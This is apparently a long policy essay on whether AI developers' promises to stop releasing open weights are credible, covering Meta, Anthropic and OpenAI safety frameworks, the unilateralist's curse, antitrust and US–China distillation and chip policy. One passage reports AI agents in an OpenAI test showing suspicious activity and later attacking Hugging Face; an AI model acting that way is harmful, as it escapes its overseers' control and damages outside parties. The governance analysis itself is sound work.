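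Zuckerberg did not propose closing models even when AI systems can improve themselves, the stage at which Bostrom most wanted a leading developer to be able to pause. He would rely on competition between several laboratories, and on people directing most of the world's computing power toward their own goals. He wrote that the laboratories should coordinate and adjust if a self-improving system showed signs of harmful behaviour, but did not explain how companies racing one another would coordinate.

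### Safety condition or commercial choice?

Meta's competitive position explains the timing of its decisions well. It kept Muse Spark closed when the model was competitive and Meta was preparing to sell access to it. It returned to open weights after falling behind again, and it released the weights of version 1.2 once it had version 1.3. The hosting clause in the licence also makes more sense as a way to protect sales than to prevent harm.

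A simple safety rule like the open-then-close policy explains the sequence less well, because Meta became more open between April and October 2026 as its models became more capable. However, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 also came out in those months, so opening a model of similar strength added less risk in October than it would have in April. A careful developer that judged releases by marginal risk might have made the same two decisions as a commercial one.

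The safety condition still has substance. Meta has published thresholds, named the people who apply them and admitted that one of its own models was high-risk before safeguards. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish much of this, but Meta published its first thresholds before that law was enacted. Zuckerberg himself gave both commercial and safety reasons in July 2025. Most likely, Meta wants to open a model when doing so serves its commercial interests, and its safety rules limit which models it may open.

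It is hard to know how firm that limit is. There is no publicly known case of Meta wanting to release a language model's weights but withholding them because the model failed its safety tests.

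## Can a promise to close later be believed?

A developer that follows the open-then-close policy asks people to accept its releases now by promising to stop before its models become dangerous. Governments, customers and rivals have to decide whether to believe this promise years before they can check it. When the time comes to stop, the developer's models will be more valuable than they have ever been, and it may no longer want to keep the promise.

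### Why good plans unravel

Economists call this problem time inconsistency: a plan that is best when announced is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that even a government that wants only the public good and understands the effects of its policies can face this problem. Their idea opened a field of research that earned them a Nobel Prize in 2004, according to Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*.

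One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government could announce that it will never build dams or levees there. But once people have built houses, protecting them is worth the expense, so the government will do it. People foresee this and build. The government makes a sensible decision at each step and still ends up with houses in the wrong place, unless a law forbids building there.

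Their main example is inflation. Prices that rise faster than people expect can reduce unemployment for a while, so a government that has promised stable prices is tempted to let them rise. People learn to expect this, and the country gets higher inflation without lower unemployment.

If companies believe that a developer will stop releasing open-weight models at a certain point, they will arrange other suppliers. If they doubt it, they may build everything on the developer's models, and stopping would then do so much damage that even a well-meaning developer might keep releasing them.

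### A developer that bears little of the harm

A self-interested developer has a simpler reason to break its promise. In a hypothetical example, its model has reached the capability threshold, and releasing the weights would earn it 3 but cause harm of 20. The developer bears only 2 of that harm, and other people bear the rest. It gains 1 by staying open, so it stays open, although society as a whole loses 17.

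Suppose also that a believable promise is worth 2 to the developer in the early years, because governments don't interfere with its releases and cautious researchers agree to work for it.

| What happens | Early gain | Gain at the threshold | Developer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People believe the promise and the developer keeps it | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| People believe the promise and the developer breaks it | 2 | 1 | 3 |
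| Nobody believes the promise | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The developer would most like people to believe its promise to close and then to stay open anyway. But anyone who can work out that it will stay open at the threshold won't believe the promise, so its payoff is 1. A penalty of more than 1 for staying open would make it close instead. The developer is better off with this penalty, because people can then believe its promise and its payoff rises to 2.

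The penalty has to be larger if the developer might escape it. With a one-in-five chance of enforcement, it must exceed 5. It also has to grow with the value of the model. If a release would earn 10 instead of 3, the developer would gain 8 by staying open, and a penalty that looked sufficient years earlier would be too small to deter it.

A bad reputation is also a penalty, since people are less likely to trust a company that has broken its word. This penalty deters best when the company expects to need people's trust for a long time, but a developer that thinks it is about to build transformative AI may expect never to need people's trust again.

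### Which way do the incentives point?

By contrast, a leading company that sells access to its models, as OpenAI was, gains by closing whatever it thinks about safety. Its promise to close is therefore easy to believe, but is weak evidence that the company is cautious.

Suppose half of all developers are cautious and half care only about money. Every leader that sells access closes, whether or not it is cautious, so seeing one close leaves the chance that it is cautious at 50%. A follower that wins customers by giving its models away would lose business by keeping the same promise. If all cautious followers close at the threshold but only one in ten of the others does, a follower that closes has about a 91% chance of being cautious. People therefore have more reason to doubt a follower's promise than a leader's, but they learn more about the follower's motives if it closes.

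To learn whether a leader is cautious, people need to see it give up something it wants. Anthropic's pause in November 2026 is a partial example. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had delayed training the model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 employees from its model-building teams to safety and security work. These steps are better evidence of caution than its closed weights. But Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to hurt the company much. Other news may also have affected the price that morning.

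A developer's incentives can also reverse after it makes a promise. OpenAI released gpt-oss after DeepSeek reduced OpenAI's lead, and Meta returned to open weights after falling behind. A leading developer's promise to stay closed is therefore most doubtful if that developer later falls behind.

### The promise to share

Making a promise to close believable also makes openness less reassuring to rivals. Some people hope openness will convince them that nobody will monopolise advanced AI, but Bostrom points out that if a developer can stop being open, its present openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI".

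A developer cannot fully convince rivals both that it will close later and that it will share its final models. If rivals are 90% sure that it will close, they can be at most 10% sure that it will share. Anything that makes closing more certain, such as a law or a business built on selling access, makes sharing less certain.

The developer can reduce the conflict by promising to share something other than its models. Bostrom suggests that developers could own stock in one another, run joint research ventures or pledge to collaborate. A laboratory that owned a tenth of a rival's shares would get a tenth of the dividends even if the rival kept its weights secret. He adds that a trusted neutral body could monitor progress at each project and help settle disputes. These arrangements would spread the money but would not give anyone else a copy of the most powerful AI, so they would not reassure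 people who fear depending on the winner.

### What could bind a developer?

A commitment device is an arrangement that penalizes breaking a promise or makes it impossible. Published capability thresholds are a mild form, because a company that ignores its own thresholds mainly risks embarrassment. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) argues that this risk can be enough to change what a company does. He helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's. He thinks that without its policy, Anthropic would not have made its safeguards against weapons questions so hard to bypass, because the work needed help from many departments with other priorities.

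A company that sets a threshold also decides whether it has reached that threshold. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked certain dangerous abilities, because the opposite conclusion would have required a pause. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

A company can also set a threshold without deciding what it will do on reaching it. OpenAI meant to add safeguards for the Critical level to its framework before any model reached that level. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), which criticises OpenAI's move away from nonprofit control, the company rated Astra as Critical without having updated the framework since April 2025. OpenAI therefore had to choose the safeguards when it already had a model it wanted to release.

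Outside evaluators make it harder for a company to hide a broken promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. Reviewers may publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information. Amodei writes that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's.

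These reviewers can warn the public but cannot stop a release. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days of being sent a report, so their comments may arrive after its board has considered the report. If a developer of open weights used the same timetable, the warning could come too late. Karnofsky explains that independent reviewers are also hard to find, partly because Anthropic's employees have many friends in the AI safety community and may become major donors to its organisations.

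An independent board could have the power to refuse a release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust approves outside reviewers and, since April 2026, can request a review itself. But the company's board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy, so the trust cannot use the policy to hold the company to an old promise. Meta's plan for its board to review releases has a similar weakness, because Zuckerberg controls the company.

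OpenAI's nonprofit has stronger powers on paper. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, they required directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested delays twice and met no resistance, so this power has had some effect.

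But everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sits on the company's board. OpenAI had one year to appoint a second director who served only the nonprofit, and had not done so by September 2026. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. In late June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's tests but advised that the test did not have to be stopped. The agents later attacked Hugging Face. The committee could have acted on the earlier warning signs only if it had heard about them, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it had.

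The agreements with the attorneys general also require OpenAI to adopt its 2018 charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. The company may therefore still be bound by the charter's pledge to help a rival that is close to building AGI, even though its 2026 principles leave that pledge out. A formal agreement with a regulator can stay in force after a company changes its mind, unlike a promise on a website, which the company can simply drop.

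A law can impose a penalty that the company does not control. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework can face a fine. But the risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise less in the document the law covers. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate, narrower framework to comply with SB 53 and the European code of practice. This framework leaves out OpenAI's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level, and mostly covers models that people outside the company use. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document.

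The fine is also small. SB 53 caps it at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company with more than $500 million. In the invented example, the fine would probably be much less than the developer gains by staying open. A law that let a court block a release would be more useful, because legislators would not have to guess years in advance how much the release would be worth.

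So far the US government has mostly relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. For now, the audits may expose a broken promise, but the accord provides no legal penalty for one.

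### How have similar promises fared?

OpenAI's earlier safety framework ruled out releasing any model with more than "medium" risk. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the new version allowed the release of high-risk models with suitable safeguards. OpenAI also added an exception, saying "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, took this to mean that none of its safety promises were fixed.

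OpenAI would have to announce any use of this exception. But a careless rival is most likely to appear during a close race, when a promise to hold back matters most. Predicting whether OpenAI will keep its promise therefore also requires predicting what its least careful competitor will do.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, less than two and a half years after making it. The 2023 policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. Anthropic's record of changes shows that it had already revised the policy several times.

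| Date | Change to Anthropic's policy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Allows up to six months of improvements between full assessments, instead of three | Looser |
| March 2025 | Drops a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Looser |
| May 2025 | Stops requiring its new security standard to withstand sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | Drops the commitment to pause, but requires regular risk reports and public safety goals | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |
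| April 2026 | Lets the trust request outside reviews and approve reviewers | Stricter |

Anthropic made the May 2025 change in the same month it first put the new security standard into effect. It said that sophisticated insiders added little to the particular risks the standard was meant to address. This may be right, but relaxing a requirement just as it begins to apply gives people a reason to doubt the company's next commitment.

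Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for dropping the pause: its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had done less than it hoped, and no company could achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. An executive also told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards.

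Anthropic still makes a narrower promise. If it builds a model capable enough to automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong safety case. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has several strong competitors, this promise might never require a delay. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances, and in November it delayed its next model, although no promise required it to.

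The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. Calling them all worthless goes too far, since in May 2025 Anthropic kept its promise to strengthen safeguards when its models became more capable. Its record suggests that companies keep promises when the burden is manageable and revise ones that would stop their main business.

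Broader surveys give a similar impression. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published their frameworks. One of the three, Zhipu (now Z.ai), has since co-published a framework for open-weight models.

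*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the public conduct of 16 companies and found clear differences between the first seven to sign and the rest. An earlier review it cites found that the first seven had tested their models for weaknesses, worked on watermarks for AI-generated content and invested in safety research. These steps cost much less than giving up a profitable release, so they are weak evidence that a company would keep a promise to close later.

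### When should a developer be free to revise its promise?

Karnofsky defends the February revision as a correction rather than a retreat. He never expected policies like Anthropic's to lead to a voluntary pause, and METR's original proposal let a company continue if its rivals were rushing ahead. He accepts that Anthropic gave the impression of a firmer promise. He thinks a commitment helps if the people who wrote it predicted the future well, but can otherwise force a company to do the wrong thing.

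He gives examples of early rules that turned out badly. Anthropic concentrated on protecting its weights and may have neglected ordinary security as a result. People understood the policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at the next capability thresholds, which he thought Anthropic could not achieve in time without a pause that might last years. The evidence of danger was also too unclear to justify a pause to outsiders. More than nine months after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against biological weapons, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He feared that a pause would look like a false alarm.

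He also denies that Anthropic can change its policy whenever it likes, because the rewrite took him about a year. Anthropic has also shown that it can meet non-binding goals, reaching its target for finding weaknesses in its own safeguards nearly three months early. But that target did not require it to give up any sales, so meeting it was only a mild test.

Time inconsistency and honest learning can look the same from outside. In both cases, a company makes a promise that seems far from coming due, then changes it as that time approaches. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, which means the company dropped the promise not long before it would have come due. The company could have sincerely believed its stated reasons and still found them easier to accept because they suited it.

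The invented example roughly shows how much flexibility is worthwhile. If a rule against release is right, following it saves society 17. If the model is harmless and the rule is wrong, following it loses 3. If the developer would otherwise always stay open, a binding rule is better unless it has more than about an 85% chance of being wrong. If the developer would close voluntarily in nine out of ten cases where it should, that limit falls to about 36%. People can therefore allow more flexibility to a developer they already have good reason to trust.

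A mistaken pause in all development could be much worse than a mistaken refusal to release weights, because a less careful rival might take the lead. If the harm to society from a mistake were 17 instead of 3, a binding rule for the more trustworthy developer would be worthwhile only if the rule's chance of being wrong was below about 9%. Karnofsky's argument therefore applies much more strongly to a promise to pause than to a promise to withhold weights. A developer that withholds weights can continue research, sell access to the model, and release the weights later if the rule turns out to be wrong.

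A developer could keep some flexibility over releasing weights without asking outsiders to rely on trust alone. It could let itself tighten its release rules immediately but loosen them only after six months' notice and with the consent of a body it does not control. Anthropic now has to publish a change to its policy no later than the day it takes effect, which could leave outsiders no time to respond. Six months' notice would give governments time to object and defenders time to prepare before anyone downloaded the model.

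## Should developers restrict alone or together?

Even a developer that keeps its promise to restrict access controls only its own papers and models. If a rival publishes the same method a month later, the developer has given up the benefits of openness to delay the method's release by a month. Restricting together would achieve more, but companies that agree to hold back may break competition law, and some of the most important developers are in China.

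### How a withheld method gets out

Rivals often discover the same idea independently. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recount how the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed in 1939 that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used up, so a chain reaction might cause an enormous explosion. He decided to tell nobody, but he correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. AI laboratories are in much the same position because they build similar models on similar chips and start from the same published research.

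People who change jobs take what they know with them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a report that Meta hired an Apple engineer with a pay package of more than $200 million. Companies pay for talent as well as secrets, but one person usually brings both. A court can order a researcher to return documents, but they will still remember which experiments failed. Outsiders can also steal a method or hear about it from a careless employee.

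Distillation lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities without learning the method that produced them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They turned these answers into 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A company would struggle to distinguish a project that small from ordinary use.

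Finally, somebody else may publish what developers withhold. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than good.

Suppose rivals have a 20% chance of gaining a method, or its benefits, within a year through each of five routes: independent discovery, departing staff, theft, distillation and another developer's paper. The chance that they gain neither is then 0.8^5, or 33%. If the developer had perfect security and its staff never left, that chance would rise only to 51%, because rivals could still discover the method, read about it elsewhere or collect the model's answers.

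### When acting alone helps

Keeping a method secret is most useful to a developer that is well ahead, because its rivals may be years from finding the method or may lack other techniques they would need to use it. If five developers are about equally advanced, each has probably found much of what the others are hiding, so one developer's secrecy protects little.

How hard the idea is to find also matters, and a developer can get some evidence of this from its own history. If three of its teams came up with a method separately, rivals have probably found it too. If one person found it by accident after years of failed attempts, it might stay secret for a long time.

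A developer's restraint can also have a larger effect if others follow its example. Suppose four rivals know a method, and each has a 30% chance of publishing it within a year. The chance that none of them will publish it is 24%. If the developer's restraint halves each rival's chance of publishing, the chance that none will rises to 52%.

Leading companies sometimes copy one another's restraint. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry in September to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a day later, Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. But giving evaluators this access costs a company much less than withholding a product. Developers that win customers by giving models away have less reason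 to show the same restraint. Other groups can also replicate a withheld model, as several did within months when OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five developers each have a model that would do more harm than good if anyone released it. All five care about the public, but each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the release to be safe. The chance that nobody makes this mistake is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one developer releases the model is 41%. With 20 developers it is 88%. In general, if each of *N* developers has a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

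When any member of a group can act for everyone, the most optimistic member decides. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even if nobody is greedy or biased. In their model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the action's harm is as large as a typical error, there is about a 50% chance that at least one member of a group of four will take it.

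In this example, one careful developer can do little to reduce the risk. If one of the five never made a mistake, the chance of a harmful release would fall only from 41% to 34%. If all five halved their error rates, it would fall to 23%. One careless developer has a larger effect, since raising a single developer's chance of error from 10% to 50% would increase the chance of a harmful release to 67%.

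Independence means that one developer's mistake doesn't change the chance that the others will make it. Real developers use similar tests, read the same research and sometimes hire the same evaluators, so a flaw in a shared test could mislead all of them at once. In the extreme case, where all five are always right or wrong together, the chance of a harmful release is 10% however many developers there are. The 41% is therefore too high if developers tend to make the same mistakes, but too low if competition makes them want to release or if they decide after one release that holding back is pointless.

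A developer can correct for the unilateralist's curse without talking to anyone. Before releasing a model that its rivals have withheld, it should ask whether it would still consider the release safe if no other developer did. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, a person acting alone should go ahead whenever the estimated benefit is above zero, but each member of a group of four should wait until the estimate exceeds zero by the size of a typical error. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that people often miss this correction and treat the curse as a problem for any group of decision-makers, however they reason.

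Voting helps more when developers' errors are independent. If the five developers released a model only when at least three judged it safe, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 41% to about 0.9%. If they all made the same mistakes, a vote would leave the chance at 10%. Developers that want to decide together should therefore test models in different ways before they compare results.

The main objection is that much progress came from people who defied their peers. Bostrom and colleagues accept this and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* relies on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply to the objection that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones. The objection is a good reason to protect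 an employee who reveals a dangerous test result against the company's wishes, but a much weaker reason to let the most optimistic developer release model weights, which nobody can take back.

### What developers have tried together

In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and campaign groups, published recommendations for responsible publication. It asked researchers to discuss how others might misuse their work, laboratories to review such risks early, and conferences to consider them when choosing papers. The recommendations don't require anyone to withhold anything. Bostrom and colleagues describe a stronger precedent in biology, where a group of journals agreed to screen papers for information that was easy to misuse. An AI company can avoid such screening by posting a paper on its own website.

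Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the forum announced an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Felstead points out that very few details of how this works are public. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that a year later the three companies were using the forum to help detect distillation by Chinese competitors. Detecting distillation serves both safety and profit, so this cooperation is weak evidence that the companies could agree on anything that would lose them money.

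OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models in 2025. Broader commitments, such as those made at the Seoul summit and in the White House accord, cover safety frameworks and audits but do not limit which methods a company may publish.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities should stop working on it and publish no related research. Other developers would hear about the failure and do the same with similar models until everyone had adequate precautions. A weakness is that rivals would learn from the warning which abilities were within reach.

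### The competition-law obstacle

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements, but they usually condemn an agreement between rivals to restrict output without looking at its benefits. A joint pause could look like such an agreement. Felstead assesses four versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme:

| Arrangement | How it works | Legal risk |
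|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Rivals sign a contract to pause when one member's model fails | Considerable; a court might condemn it automatically |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs separately with one auditor, and pauses if the auditor reports a failure at any of them | Uncertain; objective tests would help the defence |
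| Legal requirement | A government orders developers to pause | None |

A good motive may not protect developers from antitrust law if they agree to restrict publication together. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) cites a case in which the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that price competition between engineers was unsafe, because Congress had already chosen competition as its basic policy. It is less clear how a court would treat an agreement only to withhold papers, which companies give away rather than sell.

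On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division for allegedly agreeing to slow down AI. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) explains that the alleged victims are paying subscribers. The complaint contains no leaked documents. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), it treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's public response as an acceptance. It also cites OpenAI's confirmation that it had already worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. If a court accepted this reasoning, even publicly following another company's example could be legally risky.

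Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that rivals could discuss safety. Companies then approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The European Union could not grant a similar waiver because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

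Lawyers disagree about whether companies need an antitrust exemption to work together on AI safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law allows more joint safety work than one would expect from the debate over an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) contrasts this view with calls for clearer official guidance. Companies can probably share test methods and warnings now, if they don't discuss prices or release plans. An agreement to hold back models is much harder to defend, and a law requiring companies to hold them back would be safer than an exemption for such agreements.

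### Could joint secrecy become a cartel?

Companies that agreed to hide their methods would slow smaller competitors, and customers might pay more for worse models. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The leading company usually gains if every company keeps its present position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing down.

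The companies most willing to sign an agreement to keep methods secret are those that sell access to their models, and they already hide most of their methods because secrecy is profitable. The agreement would change the behaviour of developers that gain from openness, such as Meta and several Chinese companies, but they have the most reason to refuse. An agreement among only the willing companies could therefore protect their profits while adding little to safety.

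The terms of an agreement between developers to withhold research would indicate whether it served safety or limited competition. A safety agreement would name the dangerous methods it covered, require members to show the withheld work to a regulator, and expire unless somebody made the case for renewing it. It would also leave members free to publish safety research and embarrassing test results. A permanent agreement to withhold "capability research" in general would be hard to distinguish from a cartel.

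### What Chinese developers choose

Moonshot and Z.ai release the weights of their strongest public models, which is the main reason the measured lag between closed and open-weight models is only a few months. Alibaba has been less consistent. Qwen3.8-Max, released in August 2026, was the first of its top "Max" models with open weights, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum. In November the company kept the weights of its successor, Qwen4-Max, closed (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*), though it still plans to release smaller Qwen4 models.

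Alibaba sells Qwen4-Max through its cloud service, so it has an obvious commercial reason to withhold the weights. Withholding them does little to prevent misuse, because Qwen4-Max came first on only 4 of the 16 benchmarks Alibaba published and people can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot and Z.ai also withheld their weights, the effect would be much larger, because attackers would have to wait longer for the weights of a strong model. But neither company would have to slow its research, so this would do little to ease the race between laboratories.

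### What the United States does

The US government encourages American companies to release open-weight models and tries to slow their Chinese competitors. As of October 2026, it had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor issued a comprehensive policy on distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou describes limits on government purchases, support for American open models and technical defences by companies. Anthropic, for example, now stops users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

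Distillation is legal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said that engineering, algorithms and data mattered too.

A recent delay suggests that distillation matters a good deal to at least one company. Z.ai planned to release a model called GLM-5.5 in November, but better safeguards against distillation helped delay it, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime.

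Chip limits may cause longer delays. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for large amounts of advanced American computing power that Chinese companies use in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access completely. Doubling the interval would raise the best open-weight model's average lag behind the best closed one from about five months to about eight. This assumes that each new Moonshot model starts about two months behind, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, and that nobody else releases a stronger open-weight model before the next one. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the combined pressure from the US government and American rivals as a sudden threat to Chinese AI companies.

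### What American restraint is worth

These choices affect how much an American company achieves by withholding its weights or methods.

| Choice | Value of withholding weights | Value of withholding methods |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers release strong weights | Lower, because similar weights soon appear | Somewhat lower, because others can study the models |
| Chinese developers keep their best models closed | Higher, if most of them do it | Little changed, because they can still use any method they learn |
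| The US encourages American open weights | Lower, because another American company may release instead | Little changed, unless the releases come with training details |
| American companies block distillation | Higher, because fewer of the model's abilities escape through its answers | Higher, because rivals lose a way to catch up without the method |
| The US limits chips | Higher, because rival weights appear later | Higher, because rivals need efficient methods more |

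Parts of American policy work against each other. A company can watch for distillation on its own service, but not once someone has downloaded an open-weight American model and can generate as many answers as they like. Publishing methods can also offset chip limits. If a rule halved a Chinese developer's computing power, a published method that doubled what it could do with the rest would make up for the loss. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed every eight months, such a method equals about eight months of progress.

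The unilateralist's curse also applies to countries. Bostrom and colleagues note that if every developer obeys its own national law, the country that views an action most favourably is the most likely to allow it. An American law against releasing dangerous weights would therefore protect people only until a Chinese developer released a similar model, which would currently take months. The two governments have at least discussed distillation. At meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to a US official quoted by AsiaOne. They made no concrete commitments, and a shared limit on releasing weights would require much more of both countries.
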